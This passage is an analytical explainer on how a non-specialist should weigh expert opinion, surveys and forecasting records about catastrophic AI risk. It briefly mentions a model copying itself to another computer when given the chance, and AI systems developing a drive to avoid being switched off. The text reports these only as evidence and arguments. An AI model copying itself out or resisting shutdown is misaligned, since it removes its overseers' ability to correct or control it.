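The aide would need to hear from about 32 of these worried safety researchers to move as far as five of the engineers would move her, even if all 32 were independent. An unworried safety researcher is much more informative than a worried one. Only 5 per cent would be unworried if the risk were high, against 20 per cent if it were low, so meeting one should cut the aide's odds to a quarter of their previous value and her probability to under 3 per cent.

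These results depend heavily on the 80 per cent figure, which is a guess about what safety researchers would think if AI were fairly safe. If many of them would have noticed that it was safe and changed their minds or left the field, the figure might be 60 per cent, and one worried researcher would move the aide's estimate to 15 per cent instead of 12. She can look for evidence on this by asking whether researchers have become less worried when experiments went well.

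She can also ask for something more specific than worry. Most safety researchers would say "I am worried about AI" whether or not the systems they study were harmless. Someone studying a harmless system is much less likely to say "I gave a model a chance to copy itself to another computer, and it did," so that statement has a higher likelihood ratio, even if the speaker was worried from the start.

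### Goldman and Coady on followers

Goldman, whose other tests of an expert came up in the previous section, used Bayes' rule to show that sheer numbers can be worthless. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio for their agreement breaks into two parts:

ratio for X and Y together = ratio for X alone × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)

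If Y follows X blindly, as a disciple follows a guru, Y agrees with X every time. The part in brackets is then 1 divided by 1. Y believes the same things as X and so is exactly as reliable, but Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true of someone who goes along with X 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent, if that percentage is the same for true claims and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

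Y's opinion does add evidence if she is better than X at avoiding a particular mistake, for example because she ran her own experiment or listened to X's reasons and looked for flaws in them. Suppose the aide's second engineer checks the first one's report, and would endorse it 90 per cent of the time if it were right and 60 per cent if it were wrong. Her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the aide's probability from 25 per cent to 33. A fully independent second opinion would have raised it to 50.

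A small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group of followers. In Goldman's example, creationists would not become more believable than evolutionary biologists just by outnumbering them. He also thinks a novice can often assume some independence among scientists, because they criticise one another's work.

The philosopher David Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general, because a follower may have good judgement about whom to follow. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, describes Coady's example of a weather forecaster whom many sensible people trust because they know the forecaster's record. These people may be good judges of forecasters even though they would forecast badly themselves. A newcomer to the town who learns that they all believe today's forecast therefore has some reason to believe it more firmly.

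Coady's point also holds in a numerical example. Suppose the aide isn't sure how good her first engineer is. There is a 50 per cent chance that the engineer is reliable. If so, she predicts an escape 90 per cent of the time when one is coming and 10 per cent of the time when one isn't. Otherwise she is guessing, and predicts an escape 30 per cent of the time regardless. Averaging these gives the same 60 and 20 per cent as before, so her prediction still raises the aide's estimate of the chance of an escape to 25 per cent. Now a colleague who knows nothing about escapes, but has worked with the engineer for years, repeats her prediction purely because he trusts her. If he would trust her 80 per cent of the time if she were reliable and 20 per cent if she weren't, his agreement raises the aide's estimate to 38 per cent.

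This effect has a limit. If a thousand colleagues vouched for the engineer and the aide became certain that she was reliable, the aide would still reach only 50 per cent, because a reliable engineer can be wrong. Agreement among independent experts can raise the aide's confidence without such a limit.

Given these numbers, Goldman's theorem and Coady's example seem compatible. The colleague is more likely to agree when the engineer is right, because he tends to choose engineers who are right, so he does not fit the definition of a non-discriminating reflector. But Coady is correct that someone can add evidence without examining the question, which readers of Goldman could easily miss.

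Barnett's test in *Belief Dependence*, which fits both sides, is whether an outsider who knew one person's opinion could have predicted the other's. If the aide already knew that the colleague trusted this engineer, she should have moved to 38 per cent as soon as the engineer spoke, and the colleague's later agreement would add nothing. If she learns of his trust only when he agrees, his agreement is additional evidence.

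The test also applies to people who have never met but think alike. In Barnett's example, Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people do it by their strut. Both methods are 90 per cent reliable. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An outsider should consider the two answers about equally likely, because one method has failed on this chicken and the outsider can't tell which. Similarly, if a thousand forecasters all predict an escape by extending the same trend line, the aide should treat them as little more than one forecast.

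Coady applied his argument to climate change. According to *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra's (2014) review of Coady's book of the same name, Coady holds that climate scientists are obviously good at recognising who is competent in their field, so their majority view is strong evidence even if most of them rely on a few colleagues. The argument depends on climate scientists having that ability. AI researchers can probably tell which colleagues build good models, since the models either work or don't. It is less clear that they can tell which colleagues are good at foreseeing catastrophes, because they have had few chances to find out.

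Independence among experts does not always make their agreement more trustworthy. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) examines a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement is more trustworthy in groups whose members decide for themselves. The proof assumes that independent and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Dependent groups agree more often overall, so this assumption makes all their extra agreement fall on false claims. If the groups are instead assumed to be equally likely to agree on false claims, agreement is more trustworthy in the dependent groups.

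Wright still values independence, but for the variety of criticism it allows. Ten identical experts working separately would be like one expert checking the same evidence ten times. The aide might therefore do better to consult a machine learning engineer, a computer security specialist and a sceptic who have argued with one another for a month than three engineers with the same training who have never spoken to each other.

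### Information cascades

Many people can repeat a mistake without any of them being gullible. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory of how this happens, which starts from the observation that people who see others' choices often begin to behave alike.

The standard illustration uses an urn in which either two-thirds of the marbles are red or two-thirds are blue. Students take turns to draw a marble in private, put it back, and announce which colour they think is more common. A student whose evidence is evenly balanced announces the colour of her own marble.

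1. Ann draws red and says "red".
2. Ben also draws red and says "red".
3. Cara draws blue. She can work out that Ann and Ben both drew red, so she knows of two reds and one blue, and she says "red".
4. Dev realises that Cara would have said "red" whatever she drew, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was, and he says "red" too.

Everybody after Dev does the same. A hundred students may say "red", but their agreement provides only two marbles' worth of evidence. According to the blog post *an information cascade* (2010), once one colour leads by two guesses, every later student repeats it, and the group settles on the wrong colour one time in five. If the students showed their marbles instead of announcing guesses, the chance of error would shrink towards zero as more of them drew.

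Congressional offices could follow the same pattern. If two respected offices endorse a ban on superintelligence, a third may join them despite its own doubts, and a fourth may then count three endorsements. Researchers are in a better position than the students because they can publish their data, which is like showing the marble. But an aide who follows them on social media will mostly see their conclusions.

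Stating independent impressions separately has the same effect as showing the marbles. Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, gives an example with three equally competent people. Adam thinks a claim is 80 per cent likely, while Beatrice and Charlie each think it is 40 per cent likely, so the average is 53 per cent. If Beatrice has already talked to Adam, moved to 60 per cent, and reports only that figure, anyone who averages the three reports gets 60 per cent and counts Adam's view one and a half times. If she instead reports both her own assessment of 40 per cent and the 60 per cent she reached after talking to Adam, a listener can use the 40. Lewis concludes that the independent impression is usually the more useful number to publish.

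People who defer without saying so make their own estimates more accurate but slow the group's progress toward the truth. In an online discussion of the essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, one commenter describes an unpublished simulation of a crowd guessing a cow's weight. Each person announces a mixture of what they see and the average guess so far. The more they all defer, the longer the crowd takes to reach the right weight, yet each person's own guess is usually most accurate when the average makes up about 78 per cent of the mixture. The exact figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the conflict between individual and group accuracy is plausible.

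It is uncertain how well people correct for copying when they hear several opinions. The summary of *Social influence and informational independence* mentions one experiment in which participants gave less weight to opinions that were not independent, and another in which they did not.

### Choosing experts by their records

Track records would avoid these problems if non-specialists could rely on them, since an expert who keeps being right deserves a high likelihood ratio however she does it. Huang's *Track Records* describes two main difficulties that philosophers have raised. Outsiders rarely have access to what an expert used to believe, because only a fraction of it is published, and when they do find it, they often lack the knowledge to assess whether it was right. Records can also mislead because the best scientists may attempt the hardest questions, or because experts prefer to publicise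 their more controversial opinions.

One possible solution is for non-specialists to trust the experts whom other experts respect. Huang tested this with a computer simulation that removes both difficulties. Simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her beliefs, with some making larger errors than others. Every scientist's past predictions are public and correctly scored. In one version, the scientists use only their own tosses. In the other, they also move towards the opinions of colleagues with the best records, and each scientist consults between 5 and 50 per cent of the community.

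Listening to the colleagues with the best records made the community less accurate. A scientist's recognition also became a weaker sign of her accuracy, so an outsider who trusted the most respected scientists would have done worse too. Huang attributes this to the community settling too early on the opinions of a few people.

Luck probably contributes to this. A scientist who gives heads a 30 per cent chance scores 0.91 out of 1 if the coin lands tails but 0.51 if it lands heads, even if 30 per cent was exactly right. After a few tosses, some people will rank near the top only because they were lucky. The same can happen with predictions about AI. If 100 researchers who are right 60 per cent of the time each make five predictions, about eight will get all five right by chance, and journalists will turn to them for comment.

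The simulation gives the aide reason to be cautious about short records and early agreement, but not to ignore records. The simulated scientists exchange only conclusions, whereas real ones also exchange arguments and data. The aide should prefer a researcher with thirty scored predictions to one with five, and check whether the researcher made them before or after hearing what everyone else expected.

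### How modest should the aide be?

So far the aide has started from her own estimate of 10 per cent and adjusted it. Lewis, a former doctor who was working on biological risks when he wrote the essay, thinks even this can give a person's own opinion too much weight. He argues that people should believe whatever an idealised consensus of experts would imply, and give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally competent person.

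His main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed all the evidence about one tree. Adam is 80 per cent sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 per cent sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60 per cent. Adam has no better reason than the outsider to favour his own estimate, so he should say 60 as well. If he then moves back towards 80 because the leaves look convincing, he counts the leaves twice, because his 80 already takes them into account.

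The case for averaging gets stronger with more people. If their errors are unrelated, the average of 10 guesses has about a third of the typical error of one guess, and the average of 100 has a tenth. A person should also move most of the way to the others' view if they know more than she does. Lewis compares overruling the experts to consulting a sundial when an atomic clock is available. He asks anyone who has found a flaw in the experts, such as bias or a poor record, "How are you better?" Amateur economists, for example, also have political biases, and they know less economics than the experts do.

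Lewis debated this at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in 2018 with Oliver Habryka, whose work includes designing online discussion platforms. Habryka accepted much of the theory but thought people would apply it badly. He argued that in many fields, some general skills, such as making quick numerical estimates and separating correlation from causation, matter more than specialist knowledge. Superforecasters, generalists with records of high accuracy on short-range questions, have often predicted political events more accurately than specialists.

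Habryka also gives extra weight to people whose methods he can see. In the dispute over whether Iraq had chemical weapons, he would have known that experts disagreed but not how they had reached their views. If a friend whose reasoning he trusted then explained why Iraq probably had none, that could reasonably change his mind a lot. Lewis answered that a stranger who had searched the internet for two hours would deserve almost no weight against people who had studied the subject for years, and that the same search deserves no more weight when you do it yourself. He said that if some friends do reason better than professors, their predictions should be more accurate.

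Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk to whom many people in the safety community have deferred, goes further than Habryka. In *in defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis reduces Yudkowsky's position to two claims. The first is that expert communities quite often have such poor incentives to find the truth that a careful outsider can beat them. The second is that the outsider can reliably tell when this has happened. Lewis doubts both and finds Yudkowsky's examples weak. In one, about the Bank of Japan, Yudkowsky had taken the argument from a recognised authority. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replies that Yudkowsky and his circle have a very good record, so the two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same record. Lewis does count AI as the circle's one big success.

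The symmetry argument seems right for people who are equals, but the aide is not the equal of an engineer who has tested the models. Yudkowsky's second claim is especially hard for her to apply, because to overrule a field she would have to judge from outside that its incentives had failed. People with eccentric theories nearly always believe that about the experts who reject them.

But an aide cannot use modesty to work out which experts to defer to. Lewis admits this and gives an example. In the early 1940s, most specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a bomb could be many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, would have said that it could. A congressional aide of that time who followed the experts she could reach would have been wrong. Today's aide has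 a similar problem with researchers who work on unreleased models. As the EA Forum post *how modest should you be* argues, a person sometimes has to use evidence about the question itself to decide who her equals and superiors are.

How the aide weights the researchers can matter more than anything else she does. Suppose that 100 safety researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent on average, and 900 other AI researchers put it at 5 per cent. Counting every researcher equally gives 6.5 per cent, weighting the two groups equally gives 12.5 per cent, and counting only the safety researchers gives 20 per cent. Adding her own estimate as if she were one more researcher would barely change any of these figures, but her choice of weights can triple the result. To make that choice, she has to ask what the safety researchers have studied that the others haven't, and how many of the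 safety researchers were already worried when they began.

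## Surveys of what AI researchers believe about risk

The 5 and 20 per cent in the last example were made up, but the aide can look for real figures, because several teams have surveyed AI researchers. At first the results seem to conflict. One team found that the typical AI researcher sees a 5 per cent chance of advanced AI leading to something as bad as human extinction. Another found that only 3 per cent of AI researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. At a hearing, a supporter of the Sanders–Casar bill could accurately quote the first figure and an opponent the second.

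The 5 per cent figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Katja Grace is the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. The 3 per cent figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a much smaller survey, designed to find out why experts' opinions differ. In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk also polled their guests, who included leaders of the AI safety field.

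| Survey | Who answered | Fieldwork | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues | October 2023 | 15% | Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | June–July 2024 | 4% to 8%, depending on the count | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% said existential risk |
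| Field | 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students | Published 2025 | About 10% | Are catastrophic risks "generally overstated"? | 43% agreed |
| Summit poll | 59 guests who let the organisers publish their answers | February 2026 | Guests only | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

### The 5 per cent figure

Grace's team wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The team described the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for taking part.

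Almost every respondent answered two questions about disaster. In one, the team asked them to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to split 100 per cent between five long-run outcomes for humanity. In the other, the team asked for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The team randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of this question, which differed in the cause or the time limit.

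| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcomes, assuming machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from people's inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Respondents gave higher numbers in the third row than in the second, which is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it should be no more likely than the catastrophe in the second row. The median doubled, but that exaggerates the difference. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once half of them say 10 or more, and that share rose only from 47 to 51 per cent. The aide would do better to remember "around 5 or 10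 per cent" than any single figure.

Sixty-eight per cent of the same people thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

The questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and, in one case, anything "extremely bad", but news headlines reported the result as a 5 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Answering critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5 per cent respondents meant for literal extinction, and notes that some wrote in about other outcomes.

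Wording had much larger effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date for the same chance at every occupation was 2116, even though occupations seem to consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning.

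Grace doubts that AI researchers' answers would collapse in the same way. She says someone who really believes the risk is one in a million would type 0 or 1 into the box, and she finds it hard to see how they would get to 5. That seems right, but it doesn't show that researchers who answered 5 would stick to it after thinking about lightning. Her better argument is that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had probably met comparisons of this kind, gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

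### Dietterich's objection and Grace's reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

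He is right about the question in the first row of the table. A researcher who gives such machines a 50 per cent chance of ever existing, and a 5 per cent chance of disaster if they do, puts the overall risk from them at only 2.5 per cent. But the other three versions did not ask anyone to assume that the machines would exist, and their medians were just as high or higher, so the assumption cannot explain the 5 per cent.

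Dietterich also doubts that respondents carried out anything like a careful risk analysis, and would rather see funding for research that does. Grace largely agrees that the numbers are rough guesses. She thinks they are worth having because people used to say that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and because any decision to rush or restrain a technology depends on somebody's guess about the future. A legislator can accept both views and treat these rough guesses as a reason to fund a careful risk analysis.

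Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers dominate the results because busy senior people ignore emailed survey invitations. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), reports that the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years, which gives her suspicion some support, but seniority made little difference to the risk estimates.

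A more serious possibility is that people who fear AI were more willing to answer. AI Impacts has received money from funders who support work on existential risk, and some researchers know its name. Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because they disliked the questions. She also found that the median was 5 per cent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the same as the overall median, and these respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of fear.

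Dietterich shows that some people declined to respond because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that this could be true of about 10 per cent of non-respondents, though Grace thinks that unlikely. Among those who did respond, 58 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. If a tenth of the non-respondents would all have answered below 5 per cent, and the rest resembled the respondents, then about 53 per cent of everyone invited would have answered 5 per cent or more, and the median would still be 5 per cent. It would drop below that only if about one in six non-respondents were sceptics of this kind. The median is therefore fairly safe, though less so than 2,778 responses might suggest.

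### The 3 per cent figure

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They invited 99,516 people whose AI papers were in an online archive, offered no payment, and asked mostly about present-day benefits, harms and responsibilities. They included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

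The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and jobs (7 per cent). Existential risk made up 3.4 per cent.

This result is compatible with Grace's. A researcher who gives AI a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and is certain that criminals will use it for fraud, may well name fraud as her greatest worry and still think the extinction risk justifies precautions. If every researcher thought like her, Grace's team would report a median of 5 per cent and the UCL team would report that nobody put existential risk first.

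Many researchers do seem to think roughly like this. Grace's team also asked the respondents whose answers produced the 5 per cent figure how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve, and 86 per cent said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals ranked well below that, in seventh place.

The 3 per cent also depends on how the team drew its categories. They counted "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk, but had separate categories for worries about keeping AI under human control (4 per cent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2 per cent), unspecified worries about safety (1.6 per cent) and human disempowerment (1 per cent), which counts as equivalent to extinction in Grace's question. Some answers fell into more than one category, so the aide cannot add these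 figures up, but the combined share for all five is between 4 and 12 per cent. That is still much less than the nearly 25 per cent who mentioned misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control. Yet the headline of her article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, continues "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't support that conclusion, because respondents could name only one worry and may have had others.

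Grace has criticised the UCL survey in turn, partly for its low response rate. AI Impacts puts that rate at 4 per cent, counting only the 4,260 surveys that the UCL team analysed, while the UCL team puts it at 7.6 per cent, counting all 7,595 that anybody started. The rates for finished surveys are about 5 per cent for UCL and 14 per cent for Grace. The UCL team accepts that its respondents probably selected themselves to some extent. Grace's team did much more to reduce and measure this problem, so its sample deserves more trust, but the UCL question would not have measured respondents' probability estimates even with a better sample.

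### Why researchers disagree

Field wanted to know why researchers disagree so widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, which Roman Yampolskiy puts at 99 per cent and Yann LeCun puts near zero. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one big machine learning conference. The 111 who responded said whether they agreed with nine statements about AI and how well they knew certain technical terms.

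The answers fell into two clusters. Some people saw future AI as a tool that will have no goals of its own and that its owners can always switch off, while others saw it as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Those who wanted to build AGI "soon" mostly agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, scoring 3.4 out of 5 for agreement, compared with 1.8 for those who wanted never to build it. The off switch looks like a crux, so if the aide meets two researchers who disagree about a ban, she could ask each of them what would happen if an advanced system had a reason to avoid being switched off.

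Researchers also disagree about how near such systems are. In a survey of 475 AAAI members, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 per cent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the UCL survey, 51 per cent called AGI inevitable. They were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or control as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so belief in powerful AI does not reliably lead to caution.

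Field's most quoted finding is that 63 per cent of his respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew nothing beyond the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The less familiar people were with it, the more they tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Similarly, 41 per cent of those who knew little about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people, agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew the term well.

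Field suggests that some researchers are unconcerned because they have not met the arguments. If so, the aide should give less weight to sceptics who have never read the work they dismiss. But the lack of concern could also come first, since researchers who find the idea of rogue AI silly have no reason to learn its vocabulary, whereas worried ones read about it. People who know the technical terms of astrology are presumably more likely to believe in it, which is not evidence that astrology is true. Knowing the technical terms of immunology probably also goes with trusting vaccines, but in that case the knowledge does explain the trust. The correlation between familiarity and concern cannot by itself show which case AI safety resembles.

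In a small experiment, Field gave each participant one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. This counts slightly against the idea that sceptics merely lack information, but five minutes of reading is a weak test of what a month's study would do.

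The correlation is also modest, at -0.23, so familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in views on whether the risks are overstated. Perhaps ten respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. They knew the terms and worried far more than everyone else, so they may have produced much of the correlation by themselves. A more convincing study would follow new doctoral students for several years and record whether they read about safety before or after they began to worry.

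The summit poll gives an idea of what specialists in the subject believe. The median guest put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 per cent, and nine of the 59 put it at 70 per cent or more. No guest put it below 5 per cent, whereas about four in ten of Grace's respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below that. The guests have thought about the question far longer than most AI researchers, but the organisers invited them because they work on existential risk, so the aide faces the same selection problem as before. The guests also disagreed about what they were predicting. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent and attributed most of their estimate to permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

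### What researchers want governments to do

Surveys cover policy much less than risk. Grace and colleagues asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose slower than at present (only 5 per cent chose "much slower"), 27 per cent chose the current speed, and 39 per cent chose faster. Respondents agreed far more about safety research, which 70 per cent thought society should prioritise more than it does, up from 49 per cent in 2016.

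In the UCL survey, two-thirds of researchers agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Most wanted advanced models to be open source. This would make a halt harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model once the public has copies.

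Two other surveys suggest support for moderate regulation. 77 per cent of the AAAI members surveyed preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. The Pew Research Center interviewed 1,013 AI experts for a report published in April 2025. It found that they were more optimistic than the public, but that both groups wanted more regulation.

Support for slowing down may have grown since then. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Before quoting this, the aide should find out who answered and exactly what they were asked. "Slowing or stopping" can cover anything from a six-month delay to a permanent ban, and the increase from Grace's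 35 per cent could come from a different sample or question.

She should also distinguish surveys from petitions. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. That is a lot of people with access to unreleased models, but a petition doesn't show how many of their colleagues read it and refused to sign.

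Even a perfect survey on the ban would give her limited help, since enforcement and cost lie outside most researchers' expertise.

### The age of the results

The answers to Grace's survey are more than three years old, and those to the UCL survey are nearly two and a half. The summit poll is the most recent of the four main surveys, but it came five months before OpenAI's agents got onto the internet. Of the four groups surveyed, only the summit guests could have seen even the earliest of this year's models.

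AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in 2024, but the results do not seem to have appeared. AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. Three months later, her organisation's blog still listed them as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put Grace's question to 241 AI models and still used the 1,321 human answers from 2023 for comparison.

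*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts ranked AI risks. Participants in a Delphi study answer in several rounds and see how others responded. Nearly all of the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine worked for a company building the most advanced models. Their rankings are much better evidence of what people who study AI risk believe than of what AI researchers in general believe.

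Some prominent individuals have become more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a researcher at Anthropic, said in September that he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Such individual changes don't show that the whole field has moved the same way.

The most recent measurement of such a change, however, comes from the 2022 and 2023 waves of Grace's survey, between which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers' forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but their average probability of an extremely bad outcome unexpectedly fell from 14 to 9 per cent. Opinion might have shifted a lot since 2023, but the aide should not claim that it has until a survey measures it.

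### Opinion and accuracy

Surveys can settle disputes about what researchers think. Grace's results show that a lobbyist is wrong to tell the aide that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction, and that a campaigner is wrong to say that most AI researchers expect a catastrophe.

If one researcher puts the risk at 1 per cent and another at 50, at least one of them is badly wrong, and a survey cannot show which. Averaging their answers cancels out only unrelated errors, so if AI researchers share a mistaken assumption, or all lack some skill that forecasting requires, surveying another 10,000 of them would not help. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting.

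The survey should change the aide's own estimate only if researchers' answers depend on how dangerous AI really is, and they may not. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, when AI could barely write a paragraph, and still 5 per cent in 2022 and 2023. The good and bad news of those seven years may have balanced out, or "5 per cent" may be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

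Nobody can check the figure against events, either. If the century ends without a catastrophe, the researchers who said 1, 5 and 50 per cent will all have given that outcome at least a 50 per cent chance.

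## Forecasting tournaments and researchers' track records

To judge how often researchers' beliefs turn out to be right, we need their track records as well as surveys. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this raised the question of what it meant to call them experts. Tetlock then collected predictions and scored them against events. In later tournaments funded by an American intelligence research agency, the most accurate 2 per cent of each year's forecasters became known as superforecasters, and they stayed accurate over several years.

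The aide would like to test the researchers who advise her the same way, but nobody can score a forecast about the year 2100 yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock now works on such questions, has tried to address this by studying the same people's shorter-range forecasts and their reasons for disagreeing.

### The persuasion tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, everyone read another team's best arguments before settling on final answers.

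Forecasters can't be rewarded in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers needed other incentives. They rewarded participants for accuracy on short-range questions and for predicting each other's forecasts on long-range ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants also had an incentive to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

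The median AI expert finished with a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12 per cent and about 2 per cent. Both groups were well informed and had money at stake, but months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. If each had regarded the other as its equal, both should have moved far towards the middle, so presumably each thought it had some advantage that the other lacked.

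### Scoring the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is like the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile.

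Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on three standard tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. (MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.)

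| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four. Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much weight this deserves. The experts gave what happened 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did on MATH, and between 2.2 and 3.7 times on the others. If the four outcomes were independent, the aide could multiply these ratios and get about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress. But the rapid improvement of language models drove all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and a ratio of about 3 is probably more accurate.

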